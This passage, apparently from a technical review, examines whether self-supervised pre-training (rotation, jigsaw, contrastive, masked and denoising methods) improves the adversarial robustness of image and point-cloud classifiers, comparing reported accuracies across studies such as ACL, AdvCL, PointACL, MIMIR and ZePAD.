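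To check whether the gains were due to chance, Sun and colleagues repeated the baseline and one strong pre-training setting for each network and dataset with five random seeds. The gains persisted in all nine cases. On ModelNet40, average robust accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.8% for PointNet, from 61.7% to 66.9% for DGCNN and from 48.9% to 51.0% for PCT. On ScanObjectNN, it rose from 31.9% to 40.8% for DGCNN and from 20.6% to 27.2% for PCT. PointNet's gain on ScanObjectNN is the least certain because, at 2.1 points, it was not much larger than the variation between seeds.

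PointNet's gain of about 14 points on ModelNet40 looks like a special case. The same network gained at most 1.8 points on ScanObjectNN and 1.1 on ModelNet10. On ModelNet40, its results without pre-training varied more between seeds than those of any other network, and all 14 pre-trained initializations improved on them by at least 4.2 points. Adversarial training of PointNet from random weights may tend to reach a poor solution on this dataset, which almost any pre-training would help it avoid.

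The choice of network mattered more than pre-training. On all three datasets, DGCNN without pre-training was more robust than the best pre-trained PointNet or PCT. On ModelNet40, for example, it scored 62.0%, compared with 52.1% for PointNet and 51.3% for PCT.

Pre-training changed no network's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by much more than a point. It helped more on ScanObjectNN, where adversarial training from random weights had cut DGCNN's clean accuracy from 79.3% to 74.4%. Starting from standard jigsaw weights brought clean accuracy back to 79.0% and raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points. Adversarial jigsaw weights brought clean accuracy back only to 77.5% but raised robust accuracy by 10.4 points.

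The gains also hold across budgets on ModelNet40, where the best pre-trained networks beat the baselines at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. PointNet's gain in robust accuracy grew from 12.8 points at 0.02 to 18.1 at 0.06, where accuracy rose from 25.1% to 43.2%. PCT gained only 0.6 points at 0.02 and 2.4 at 0.06. Sun and colleagues also found gains against several attacks not used in training.

### Which pretext task helps most

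Jigsaw was usually the best pre-training task, with the highest robust accuracy in six of the nine combinations of network and dataset and a tie for first in a seventh. Its lead was clearest with DGCNN on ModelNet40, where the four jigsaw versions averaged about 66%, compared with 63.1% for rotation and 62.5% for autoencoding. With PCT on the same dataset, all three tasks averaged between 50% and 51%, so the choice hardly mattered. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had ranked jigsaw last for images.

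Rotation was the least reliable task. Five of the eight losses came from standard rotation pre-training, four of them on ModelNet10. There it lowered DGCNN's robust accuracy from 86.3% to 84.9% with six directions and 85.3% with 18. PointNet's fell from 79.7% to 79.0% and 79.3%, respectively. These losses are small, but the ModelNet10 baselines varied little between seeds, so the DGCNN losses are probably more than noise.

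Adversarial rotation pre-training nevertheless gave PCT its highest robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN, 28.7% with six directions. With 18 directions it reached 26.9%, and the best jigsaw result was 27.4%. Standard rotation pre-training had left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 20.6% and 20.1% against a baseline of 20.5%. Sun and colleagues report a 6.9-point improvement for PCT on this dataset, which matches the jigsaw figure, but their results show a gain of 8.2 points from rotation.

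They also tried contrastive pre-training in a preliminary experiment based on an earlier method, PointContrast. One version matched two rotated and slightly jittered copies of the same object, and the other matched individual points between two views. On ModelNet40, the two versions raised PointNet's robust accuracy to 47.5% and 47.0%, but they gained less than a percentage point for DGCNN and nothing for PCT. The results on ScanObjectNN were better, with gains of up to 5.7 percentage points for DGCNN and 4.6 for PCT, though still below the best jigsaw results.

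Sun and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small for contrastive learning, which usually requires a lot of data. PointContrast used 2.5 million views from more than 1,500 indoor scans, while ModelNet40 has 9,843 training objects. A poor result at this scale doesn't show that contrastive pre-training would fail with more data.

### Standard or adversarial pre-training

On ModelNet40, attacking the jigsaw task during pre-training made little difference. With the better number of cubes in each case, PointNet scored 50.9% after standard jigsaw pre-training and 52.1% after adversarial pre-training, while PCT scored 51.1% and 51.3%. DGCNN did better with standard pre-training, scoring 67.4% against 65.8%. Across all seven versions of the tasks, adversarial pre-training lowered PointNet's average by 1.4 points and DGCNN's by 0.9.

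On the other datasets, adversarial pre-training worked better than standard pre-training for DGCNN and PCT. On ScanObjectNN, the best jigsaw result rose from 35.3% with standard pre-training to 41.3% with adversarial for DGCNN, and from 24.6% to 27.4% for PCT. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but the pattern extends to the other tasks. All seven adversarial starting points for DGCNN on ScanObjectNN gave higher robust accuracy than all seven standard ones; the lowest adversarial result was 36.2% and the highest standard result was 36.0%. For PCT on ModelNet10, the lowest adversarial result was also above the highest standard one, at 82.1% and 81.9%. PointNet showed almost no difference on either dataset.

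These results are stronger evidence for adversarial pre-training than the original image experiments, where adversarial and standard pre-training gave nearly the same average. They still support standard pre-training as an option that takes less compute, since it provided most of the gain on ModelNet40 and needs no attack in the first 250 epochs.

### Results under dropping and adding

Sun and colleagues also trained networks against attacks that drop or add points instead of shifting them, using only jigsaw for pre-training. The table gives robust accuracy on ScanObjectNN, in per cent, for whichever number of cubes did better in each case.

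| Attack | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With standard jigsaw | With adversarial jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | PointNet | 48.5 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Dropping | DGCNN | 60.9 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| Dropping | PCT | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Adding | PointNet | 57.6 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Adding | DGCNN | 38.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Adding | PCT | 39.6 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 65.5 |

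Pre-training helped every network against both attacks. PCT benefited most, with gains of 6.4 points under dropping and 8.7 under adding. Standard jigsaw was slightly better against dropping, and adversarial jigsaw was better against adding.

ModelNet40 left less room for improvement. Adversarial training alone gave between 88.6% and 93.6% accuracy under point-dropping attacks, and the best jigsaw pre-training added 0.5 percentage points for PointNet, 0.7 for DGCNN and 3.1 for PCT. Under point-adding attacks, the gains were 0.1, 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively.

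Some networks scored higher under the point-dropping attack than on clean data. On ModelNet40, DGCNN with adversarial training alone classified 89.1% of complete objects correctly but 93.6% of those with 100 points missing. Sun and colleagues explain that the network had always trained on clouds with missing points and therefore fitted them better. An attacker free to delete fewer points could delete none, so robust accuracy against the worst possible deletion can't exceed clean accuracy. The figures measure how well networks handle the clouds this attack produces, and probably overstate security against an attacker who can choose how many points to delete.

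### Labelling the parts of an object

In part segmentation, the network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as a chair's seat, back, arm or leg. The usual measure is mean intersection-over-union. For each part, it divides the number of points in both the predicted part and the true part by the number in either.

On ShapeNetPart, another collection of design models, adversarial training raised this score under attack from 32.5% to 62.7% for PointNet, from 42.0% to 69.5% for DGCNN and from 34.6% to 67.8% for PCT. The best jigsaw pre-training added only 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. Rotation pre-training barely helped PointNet and did not help the others. All four versions of adversarial pre-training lowered PCT's score, by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

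Even after ordinary training, networks kept a much higher score on this task than in classification. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because all the objects face the same way. Points in the lower half of a chair usually belong to its legs, so a network can learn to label many points from position alone. Moving a point by 0.05 in a space two units wide rarely changes which half it is in. The networks also receive the object's class as an input, so the attacker can't cause errors by making a chair look like a table. Both advantages leave less room for pre-training to improve the score.

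### Combining the networks

As in the image experiments, Sun and colleagues combined networks fine-tuned from different pretext tasks. They took one network each for rotation, jigsaw and autoencoding, and scored each class by either the highest or the mean of the three networks' raw scores. They then ran the 200-step attack on the combined network, with gradients passing through all three networks.

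On ModelNet40, the best ensembles reached a robust accuracy of 53.5% with PointNet, 69.4% with DGCNN and 57.9% with PCT, which is 15.6, 7.4 and 8.8 points above adversarial training alone. They beat the best single pre-trained networks by only 1.4 points for PointNet and 2.0 for DGCNN. For PCT the margin was 6.6 points, three times the gain from pre-training itself. On ScanObjectNN, the best ensembles beat the best single networks by 1.8 points for PointNet, 1.3 for DGCNN and 0.2 for PCT.

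Sun and colleagues credit the variety of pretext tasks. On ModelNet40, a network's robust accuracy was at least ten points higher against attacks made on a network with a different pretext task than against attacks made on the network itself. But the gap was also about ten points when the two networks shared a pretext task and differed only in their random seeds. On ScanObjectNN, the gap with different tasks was about 15 points, so the tasks may add some variety beyond what random seeds provide. Like Chen and colleagues, they don't report results for an ensemble without pre-training, which would show how much the tasks add.

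### Newer kinds of pre-training under attack

Researchers now pre-train point-cloud networks mostly by hiding parts of objects or by matching objects with images and text. *Representation Learning for Point Cloud Understanding* describes masked methods including Point-BERT, which trains a network to recover codes for the hidden patches, and Point-MAE, which reconstructs the points themselves. Several later experiments attack networks pre-trained with newer methods, but none repeats the central comparison between adversarial fine-tuning from pre-trained weights and from random weights.

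The closest study, Luo, Qu and Gao's *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (2024), attacked four models that had learned to match point clouds with the representations of models like CLIP, which places images and their captions in a shared space. The four models classify an object by finding the class name whose representation is most similar to the object's, without training on labelled examples from the test dataset. One of them, ReCon, also uses masked reconstruction. None of the four had adversarial training.

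All four models failed almost completely under a 50-step PGD attack on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.05, the one Sun and colleagues use. Robust accuracy was 3.5% for ReCon, 2.7% for ULIP, 2.1% for ULIP-2 and 0.0% for Uni3D. Uni3D had the highest clean accuracy, at 86.3%, but its robust accuracy was only 0.3% even at a budget of 0.01. More capable pre-training improved ordinary classification without making the models robust, which fits the finding from images that pre-training does not replace adversarial fine-tuning.

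Luo and colleagues propose a different pretext task, in which the network receives a cloud with random noise on every coordinate and reconstructs the clean one. Their model's accuracy was between 13.0% and 20.7% under the same PGD attack, depending on its settings. A closely related attack with a different starting position reduced accuracy to between 3.5% and 10.1%, which is the better estimate of the model's robustness.

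The model also adds random noise to its input when classifying. In a shorter attack with a budget of 0.01, a single pass of the model scored 23.7% without this noise and up to 47.8% with it. Much of the apparent robustness therefore comes from randomness at test time, not from the pretext task alone. A fair test of such a defence must average the attack's gradient over many random draws, and Luo and colleagues don't report doing this.

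Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, come closer to combining newer pre-training with adversarial training. They freeze the weights of PointCLIP V2, which adapts CLIP to point clouds, and train a few additional input vectors, called prompts. They train these on a mixture of clean and attacked clouds, using three other pre-trained models as teachers. On ModelNet40, average accuracy under eight attacks was 21.1% for the original model, 65.9% with adversarial training and 72.6% with the prompts.

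This suggests that training a small number of values can make a pre-trained model much harder to fool. Gu and colleagues don't include a version of the network that starts from random weights, so we can't tell how much the pre-training contributed. Clean accuracy also rose from 71.0% to 90.5%, so part of the improvement comes from learning the dataset. Their PGD attack was also weak. It lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 63.8%, whereas the PGD attack in the 2021 experiments reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero.

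*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) found that papers on point-cloud robustness used such different datasets, attacks and budgets that readers could not compare their results fairly.

Larger systems built on pre-trained encoders are also vulnerable. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked PointLLM and GPT4Point, which describe 3D objects in words and use Point-BERT as their encoder. When any wrong class counted as a success, the attacks succeeded on 82.6% to 92.9% of ModelNet40 objects. Those successes include objects that the models would have named wrongly without an attack. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded only 12.1% to 17.9% of the time. These rates can't be compared with the robust accuracies from 2021, because Liu and Cheung penalised visible distortion instead of setting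 a fixed budget and neither model had a built-in defence.

Other recent work leaves the same gap. *UPP* (2025) addresses the weakness of pre-trained models on noisy and incomplete clouds, but not on clouds altered by a deliberate attack. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) tests five networks, including PointNet and DGCNN, with ordinary training, adversarial training and a new form of regularisation, but pre-training is not one of these settings. *PointACL* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2022) does use adversarial attacks during pre-training, with contrastive learning. There appears to be no published test of whether masked or multimodal pre-training improves on adversarial training from random weights, so the case for pre-training first on point clouds still rests mainly on rotation, jigsaw and autoencoding tasks.

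## The case for learning robustness during pre-training

In the experiments so far, pre-training provides better starting weights, but most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning on labelled data. Some researchers attack the encoder, or backbone, during pre-training, hoping to make its features hard to disturb before any labels are used. A user could then freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on clean labelled data, with no attacks and little computation. One organisation would run the attacks once, and everyone who reused the encoder would benefit.

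Chen and colleagues' frozen networks fell well short of this in 2020, reaching at most 18.22% robust accuracy when the remaining layers were trained only on clean images. Contrastive learning looked more promising because it already trains a network to ignore changes to an image, and an adversarial perturbation is another such change.

### One update of adversarial contrastive learning

Jiang and colleagues built Adversarial Contrastive Learning (ACL) on SimCLR, the contrastive method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues. For each image's two random views, v₁ and v₂, the encoder f produces features, h = f(v), and a small extra network called the projector turns these into z = g(h). The loss for the first view is

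$$\ell(v_1, v_2) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_2)/t\right)}{\sum_{k\neq 1}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_1, z_k)/t\right)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and t, the temperature, controls how much the most similar views dominate the sum. The sum covers every other view in the batch. With 512 images, that means v₂ and 1,022 views of other images. The full loss adds the same term with v₁ and v₂ swapped.

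The network in effect treats each image as its own class, so an attacker can raise the loss without knowing any label. Suppose a batch has two images and t = 0.5. If z₁ has a similarity of 0.9 with z₂ and 0.1 with both views of the other image, the loss is 0.34. A perturbation that changes these similarities to 0.5 and 0.4 raises the loss to 0.97, because z₁ is now almost as similar to the other image's views as to the second view of its own image.

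The best version of ACL trains on clean and attacked pairs together:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell(v_1, v_2) + \max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\,\|\delta_2\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(v_1+\delta_1,\; v_2+\delta_2)\right]$$

One update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of unlabelled images and make two random views of each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run five steps of PGD on the pixels of both views to raise the contrastive loss.
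3. Compute the loss on the clean pairs and on the attacked pairs, and add the two.
4. Adjust the weights of the encoder and projector to lower the total.

After 1,000 epochs, Jiang and colleagues discard the projector and keep the encoder.

They also keep two sets of parameters for batch normalisation, which rescales features to a standard mean and spread. Clean and attacked images produce features with different statistics, and a single set fits neither. Robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning was 52.82% with two sets and 40.10% with one.

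### Results after full fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of placing the attack. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned all the weights with TRADES. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| Contrastive, no attack | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| Attack on both views | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| Attack on one view | 80.82 | 52.11 |
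| Clean pair plus attacked pair | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Attacking the pre-training task clearly helped here, but it had barely changed Chen and colleagues' average across rotation, jigsaw and Selfie. Contrastive pre-training without an attack added only 0.61 points of robust accuracy, while the best adversarial version added 3.46. The placement of the attack also mattered, since training only on attacked pairs reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to enforcing worst-case consistency too aggressively.

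On a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the gain in robust accuracy shrank to 1.26 points (from 55.46% to 56.72%). Pre-training did make fine-tuning much faster. The pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 47.38% after one epoch, while the same network with random weights needed about 75 epochs. That saving doesn't justify 1,000 epochs of adversarial pre-training for a single classifier, so pre-training saves computation overall only if the encoder is reused.

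The gain was largest when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of CIFAR-10, the semi-supervised procedure described earlier reached 50.67% robust accuracy and 75.66% clean accuracy starting from ACL weights, about 13 and 22 points higher than from Selfie weights. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the labels that the network predicted for the remaining images. With ACL, 86.73% of these labels were correct, compared with 46.75% with Selfie. A network pre-trained contrastively without an attack might have predicted labels just as well, but Jiang and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

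### Two ways to lose robustness

The original hope was to get robustness from a frozen encoder, but ACL did less well in that setting. Its robust accuracy was 30.31% with a linear layer trained on clean images, and 44.22% when that layer was trained adversarially. Both results use the normalisation parameters from the attacked images. With the parameters from the clean images, the same encoder had a higher clean accuracy, 91.02%, but a robust accuracy of only 0.20%, and adversarial training of the linear layer did not help.

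Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, describe the robustness from pre-training as easily forgotten and argue that the cause is the change of task in fine-tuning. Learning to tell individual images apart doesn't teach a network which differences separate a cat from a dog. Its features may resist attacks on the contrastive loss and still lie close to the boundary between two classes.

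"Forgotten" covers two different failures, though. Full fine-tuning on clean images overwrites the robust features, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A frozen encoder doesn't change, but the new linear layer relies on features that an attacker can still move across a class boundary. Better pre-training could fix the second problem, but it could fix the first only by making robust features very hard to overwrite.

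Fan and colleagues address the second with a method called AdvCL, which gives the encoder something like a classification task during pre-training. They first pass the unlabelled images through another pre-trained network and sort the resulting features into K clusters. Each image's cluster number, c, becomes its pseudo-label. The encoder then minimises

$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}}^{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\left(\phi(f(x+\delta)),\, c\right)\right]$$

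The first term is an adversarial contrastive loss, and the second is ordinary adversarial training with clusters in place of classes. φ is a temporary linear layer that predicts the cluster, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Since the number of classes in a later task is unknown, Fan and colleagues average the second term over five clusterings, with K = 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500.

AdvCL also changes the contrastive term. ACL attacks the random crops, but an attacker at test time perturbs the whole image. AdvCL therefore leaves the two crops clean and adds the attacked whole image as a third view. A fourth view keeps only the image's fine detail.

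The next table shows their results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The "linear" columns use a frozen encoder with a linear layer fitted to clean images, and the "full" columns use full adversarial fine-tuning. The first row is an encoder from adversarial training with human labels, and RoCL is another adversarial contrastive method from 2020.

| Pre-training | Linear: clean | Linear: PGD | Linear: AutoAttack | Full: clean | Full: PGD | Full: AutoAttack |
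|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

AdvCL with a linear layer beats the encoder trained with labels by six points under PGD, but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack, the more reliable test. That the two are nearly tied is still notable, because the AdvCL encoder learned without human labels. They were also nearly equal on CIFAR-100, at 19.78% and 19.53%.

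ACL's linear result under PGD is 42.87% here, 12 points above the figure Jiang and colleagues reported. Since two groups' results for the same method differ this much, small differences on this test deserve little weight.

After full adversarial fine-tuning, AdvCL leads ACL by only half a point under AutoAttack. AdvCL's extra design work matters mostly for users who freeze the encoder, and they still score about seven points lower than with full fine-tuning. Both methods are also far below the top *RobustBench* entry, at 73.71%, though that entry is a much larger network.

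Fan and colleagues' ablations give limited support to their diagnosis. Adding pseudo-labels, their remedy for the change of task, raised linear robust accuracy under PGD by 1.56 points from 48.89%, and clean accuracy by 3.12 points. Moving the attack from the crops to the whole image made a bigger difference. Robust accuracy was 43.51% with attacked crops alongside clean ones and 50.19% with the attacked whole image. Much of the apparent forgetting seems to have come from training against one kind of attacked image and testing on another. However, these ablations use PGD, which overstated AdvCL's advantage in the main results.

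The pseudo-labels don't require extra data. The main version takes its clusters from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but ten clusters from a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 alone gave 50.10%.

Some robustness also carried over to other images. Fan and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear layer on STL-10, which has ten similar classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.74% for AdvCL, 25.29% for ACL and 22.26% for the encoder trained with labels.

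### Frozen encoders for point clouds

Huang and colleagues adapted this approach to 3D objects in 2022. Their method, PointACL, also uses four views: two random alterations of an object, an attacked copy of one of them, and a copy that keeps only the points where the surface bends sharply, such as edges and corners. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{contrastive}}(v_1, v_2, x_{\text{hd}}, x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(h_1, h_{\text{adv}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(h_{\text{adv}}, h_{\text{hd}})$$

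where x_hd is the copy with the sharply bending points, x_adv is the attacked copy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. α and β weight the last two terms.

Those terms act on h, the encoder's output features, rather than z, the projector's output. The earlier methods ACL and RoCL search for perturbations that change z, even though users discard the projector and classify from h. PointACL instead searches for perturbations that change h, then trains the encoder to keep h stable under them.

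Huang and colleagues pre-trained PointNet on ModelNet40, froze it and trained a linear layer on clean objects. The attack moved each coordinate by up to 0.01 in seven steps.

| Pre-training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attack | 86.33 | 4.03 |
| RoCL | 85.22 | 8.72 |
| ACL | 85.85 | 10.25 |
| PointACL without the sharp-surface view | 82.28 | 24.26 |
| PointACL | 80.71 | 27.51 |
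| Supervised adversarial training | 82.54 | 44.49 |

PointACL is much more robust than the methods borrowed from images, but it is 17 points behind adversarial training with labels, a gap that had closed on CIFAR-10. The supervised baseline also looks weak. Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet scored 37.9% against an attack with 200 steps and five times the budget, on objects scaled to a similar size. PointACL would probably be further behind a better-tuned baseline.

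The term that ties h₁ to h_adv contributes most to robustness. Setting α to 1 instead of 0, without the β term, raised robust accuracy from 11.94% to 25.77%. The choice of features to attack matters less by itself. When Huang and colleagues made ACL and RoCL attack h, robust accuracy fell to 6.24% and 5.83% respectively. Attacking h seems to help only if the loss also penalises changes in h.

A larger α gives more robustness and less clean accuracy, and the best value depends on the data. With an encoder pre-trained on ModelNet40 and a linear layer trained on ShapeNetCore, a larger collection of design models, ACL had 2.99% robust accuracy, while PointACL had 13.34% with α = 1 and 26.12% with α = 10. With the datasets swapped, ACL had 16.09%, and PointACL did worse with α = 1 (10.56%) but better with α = 10 (18.96%).

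In a second task, a frozen DGCNN encoder labelled every point in scans of indoor rooms. Under attack, PointACL classified 39.08% of points correctly, compared with 13.85% for SimCLR and 55.61% for supervised adversarial training, so it again closed part of the gap between the other two methods.

These results don't show whether PointACL is a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues describe such a test but report results only for the frozen setting.

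### Reconstructing clean images

Contrastive methods compare two views, whereas MIMIR, from Xu and colleagues, trains an encoder to undo an attack. It hides 75% of an image's patches at random and perturbs the visible ones with a single PGD step that raises the reconstruction error. A decoder then has to rebuild the whole clean image from the encoder's output:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, \left\| g(f(x+\delta)) - x \right\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

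In this formula, g is the decoder, z is the encoder's output, and f receives only the visible patches. The last term penalizes mutual information and has a very small weight. Because the target is the clean image, encoding details of the perturbation does not help reconstruction. Each update also takes little compute by the standards of adversarial training, since the encoder processes a quarter of the patches and the attack takes one step.

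MIMIR was tested on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, is far harder than CIFAR-10, and usually has a perturbation budget of 4/255. The best comparison is with an earlier recipe that also combined ordinary pre-training with 300 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, using the same two-step attack. MIMIR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.04% to 46.10% for a small vision transformer with 22 million weights, and from 50.30% to 54.28% for one with 87 million. Clean accuracy improved by about two points in both cases.

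On other architectures, there was almost no difference. MIMIR scored 48.76% against 48.60% on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. On Swin transformers, which process an image in local windows, it scored slightly lower on the medium-sized version (55.90% against 56.16%) and slightly higher on the large one (59.68% against 59.56%).

Xu and colleagues also built up the recipe for the small transformer one part at a time, which shows where the robustness comes from:

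| Pre-training | Adversarial fine-tuning | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1-step, 100 epochs | 31.40 |
| Clean images with labels | 1-step, 100 epochs | 33.70 |
| Masked autoencoder, no attack | 1-step, 100 epochs | 35.64 |
| MIMIR | 1-step, 100 epochs | 37.22 |
| MIMIR | 2-step, 100 epochs | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | 2-step with adaptive step size, 100 epochs | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | 2-step with adaptive step size, 300 epochs | 46.10 |

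A plain masked autoencoder accounts for 4.24 of the 5.82 points that pre-training adds. The attack and the information penalty together add the other 1.58. This smaller gain is probably not noise, because repeated runs on ImageNet varied by only about a tenth of a point under PGD. But stronger and longer fine-tuning added nearly nine points, far more than the choice of pre-training did.

MIMIR still requires adversarial fine-tuning, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained all the weights on clean images instead, robust accuracy was below 1% on all three of their datasets, even after only five epochs. But five or ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning gave almost the same accuracy as 100. That supports a weaker form of the original hope, in which pre-training makes this compute-intensive stage much shorter.

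Noisy image modelling keeps the decoder, which other methods throw away after pre-training. In *Beyond Pretrained Features*, You, Liu and colleagues (2023) pre-train an encoder and decoder to remove random noise from images, without using adversarial attacks. The encoder alone gives no protection. A classifier fine-tuned from it had 0.00% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, as did one fine-tuned from a masked autoencoder.

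The protection comes from using the whole denoiser at test time. The defence, De³, adds strong random noise to every image, cleans it with the pre-trained encoder and decoder, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images cleaned in the same way. At a standard deviation of 70 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the noise is about 17 times as large as an attacker's budget of 4, and the denoiser tends to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

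At that noise level, clean accuracy was 78.68% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.24%. Doubling the noise lowered clean accuracy to 70.69% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.70%. A user can therefore trade clean accuracy for robustness without retraining, if pre-training used many noise levels. Networks pre-trained at a single level cleaned images poorly at other levels.

For comparison, You and colleagues ran 20 epochs of adversarial training on the same kind of network. The network reached 34.56% when it started from masked-autoencoder weights and 19.50% when it started from random weights. De³ roughly matches the higher figure without using attacks at any stage of training. But 34% is low for this network, which reached 54.28% with MIMIR and a longer training schedule. You and colleagues acknowledge that De³ trails newer adversarial training methods.

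De³'s robustness also depends on randomness, so a weak attack would overestimate it. Its accuracy fell from 39.82% under ten-step PGD to 33.70% under the version of AutoAttack meant for random defences. The adversarially trained networks lost about five points with the same change, so De³'s score does not appear to come mainly from hidden gradients, although an attack designed for it could lower the figure further.

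### Reusing one encoder for many tasks

Most public encoders were pre-trained without adversarial examples, and most people who download them have no say in the pre-training. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) considers an attacker who downloads the same encoder and uses it to make perturbations that fool classifiers built on it, without knowing what those classifiers do.

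The defence, ZePAD, adds robustness after pre-training. It combines three encoders. Two are public ones from different self-supervised methods, which the defender fine-tunes adversarially with labels. The third learns only from the defender's own clean images. Each has its own classification layer, and the more confident ones count for more in the final answer. If m is an encoder's highest class probability, its weight is proportional to

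$$m\, e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

An encoder whose highest class probability is 0.9 gets about six times the weight of one whose highest is 0.5. Lei and colleagues expect the third encoder to be the most confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones.

Across 11 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy on attacked photographs of house numbers from 13.11% with the undefended encoder to 86.97%, and clean accuracy from 66.41% to 94.59%. These figures aren't comparable with those for AdvCL or MIMIR, because the attacker in ZePAD's main experiments knows how the public encoder was made but does not attack the combined system. The perturbations therefore have to transfer to encoders they were not made for.

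In an ablation on animal photographs, combining the encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 35.46% to 59.40%, and adversarial fine-tuning then raised it to 74.71%. More than half of the gain came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted. An attacker with full access could try to cause confident mistakes, which the weighting would amplify.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether one round of adversarial fine-tuning could serve several tasks, and found that the robustness only partly carried over. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 59.47% robust accuracy on the house numbers, well above the 13.11% without defense but 27 points below fine-tuning on the house numbers directly.

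Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that robustness can carry over completely in one simple setting. The model is a linear transformer, which has no softmax function in its attention layers. It adapts to a new task by in-context learning, in which a user supplies N clean labelled examples along with the input to classify, and the weights stay fixed. This takes even less computation than training a linear layer.

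Every task in the theorem has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs of the form

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$$

The mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for all tasks. U is a random rotation or reflection that differs from task to task, so the transformer must infer from the examples which input directions carry information. The attacker may move the input by up to ε√d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

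For known U, the best possible robust classifier is linear, with weights

$$w = U(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Suppose that there are two features, each with mean 1, and that their variances are 0.1 and 1. Without an attacker, the best weights are 10 and 1, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the steadier feature. An attacker can exploit this by moving that one feature. When the attacker can move the input by about 1.04, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.91 and 0.5, which spreads the classifier's reliance more evenly.

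Kumano shows that adversarial pre-training on T tasks leads the transformer to this rule. Its robust error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

When the transformer is pre-trained without an attacker, its robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount if μ is spread over directions with at least two different variances. This holds even with unlimited tasks and examples, because the transformer learns the weights that suit clean data, and training on more clean examples does not change them.

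The result depends on several assumptions. The attacker's budget must be smaller than the length of μ, or the attack could cancel the difference between the classes. The transformer must have at least as many layers as there are distinct variances along μ. The guarantee applies to the weights with the lowest adversarial training loss, which ordinary training may not find, though Kumano proves convergence for a restricted two-layer case. Most importantly, the new tasks must share μ and Σ with the old ones.

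Pre-training here is supervised, since every task has class labels and the loss compares the transformer's prediction with the true label of the attacked input. The theorem therefore supports the idea that robustness can transfer to new tasks using only clean examples, but it gives no evidence that an encoder can acquire that robustness without labels.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class tasks made from real photographs, and tested them on classes absent from pre-training. Adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256 and from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet. It also lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 77.4% to 67.0%. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack, so the robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely above that baseline.

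## The case for self-supervision during adversarial training

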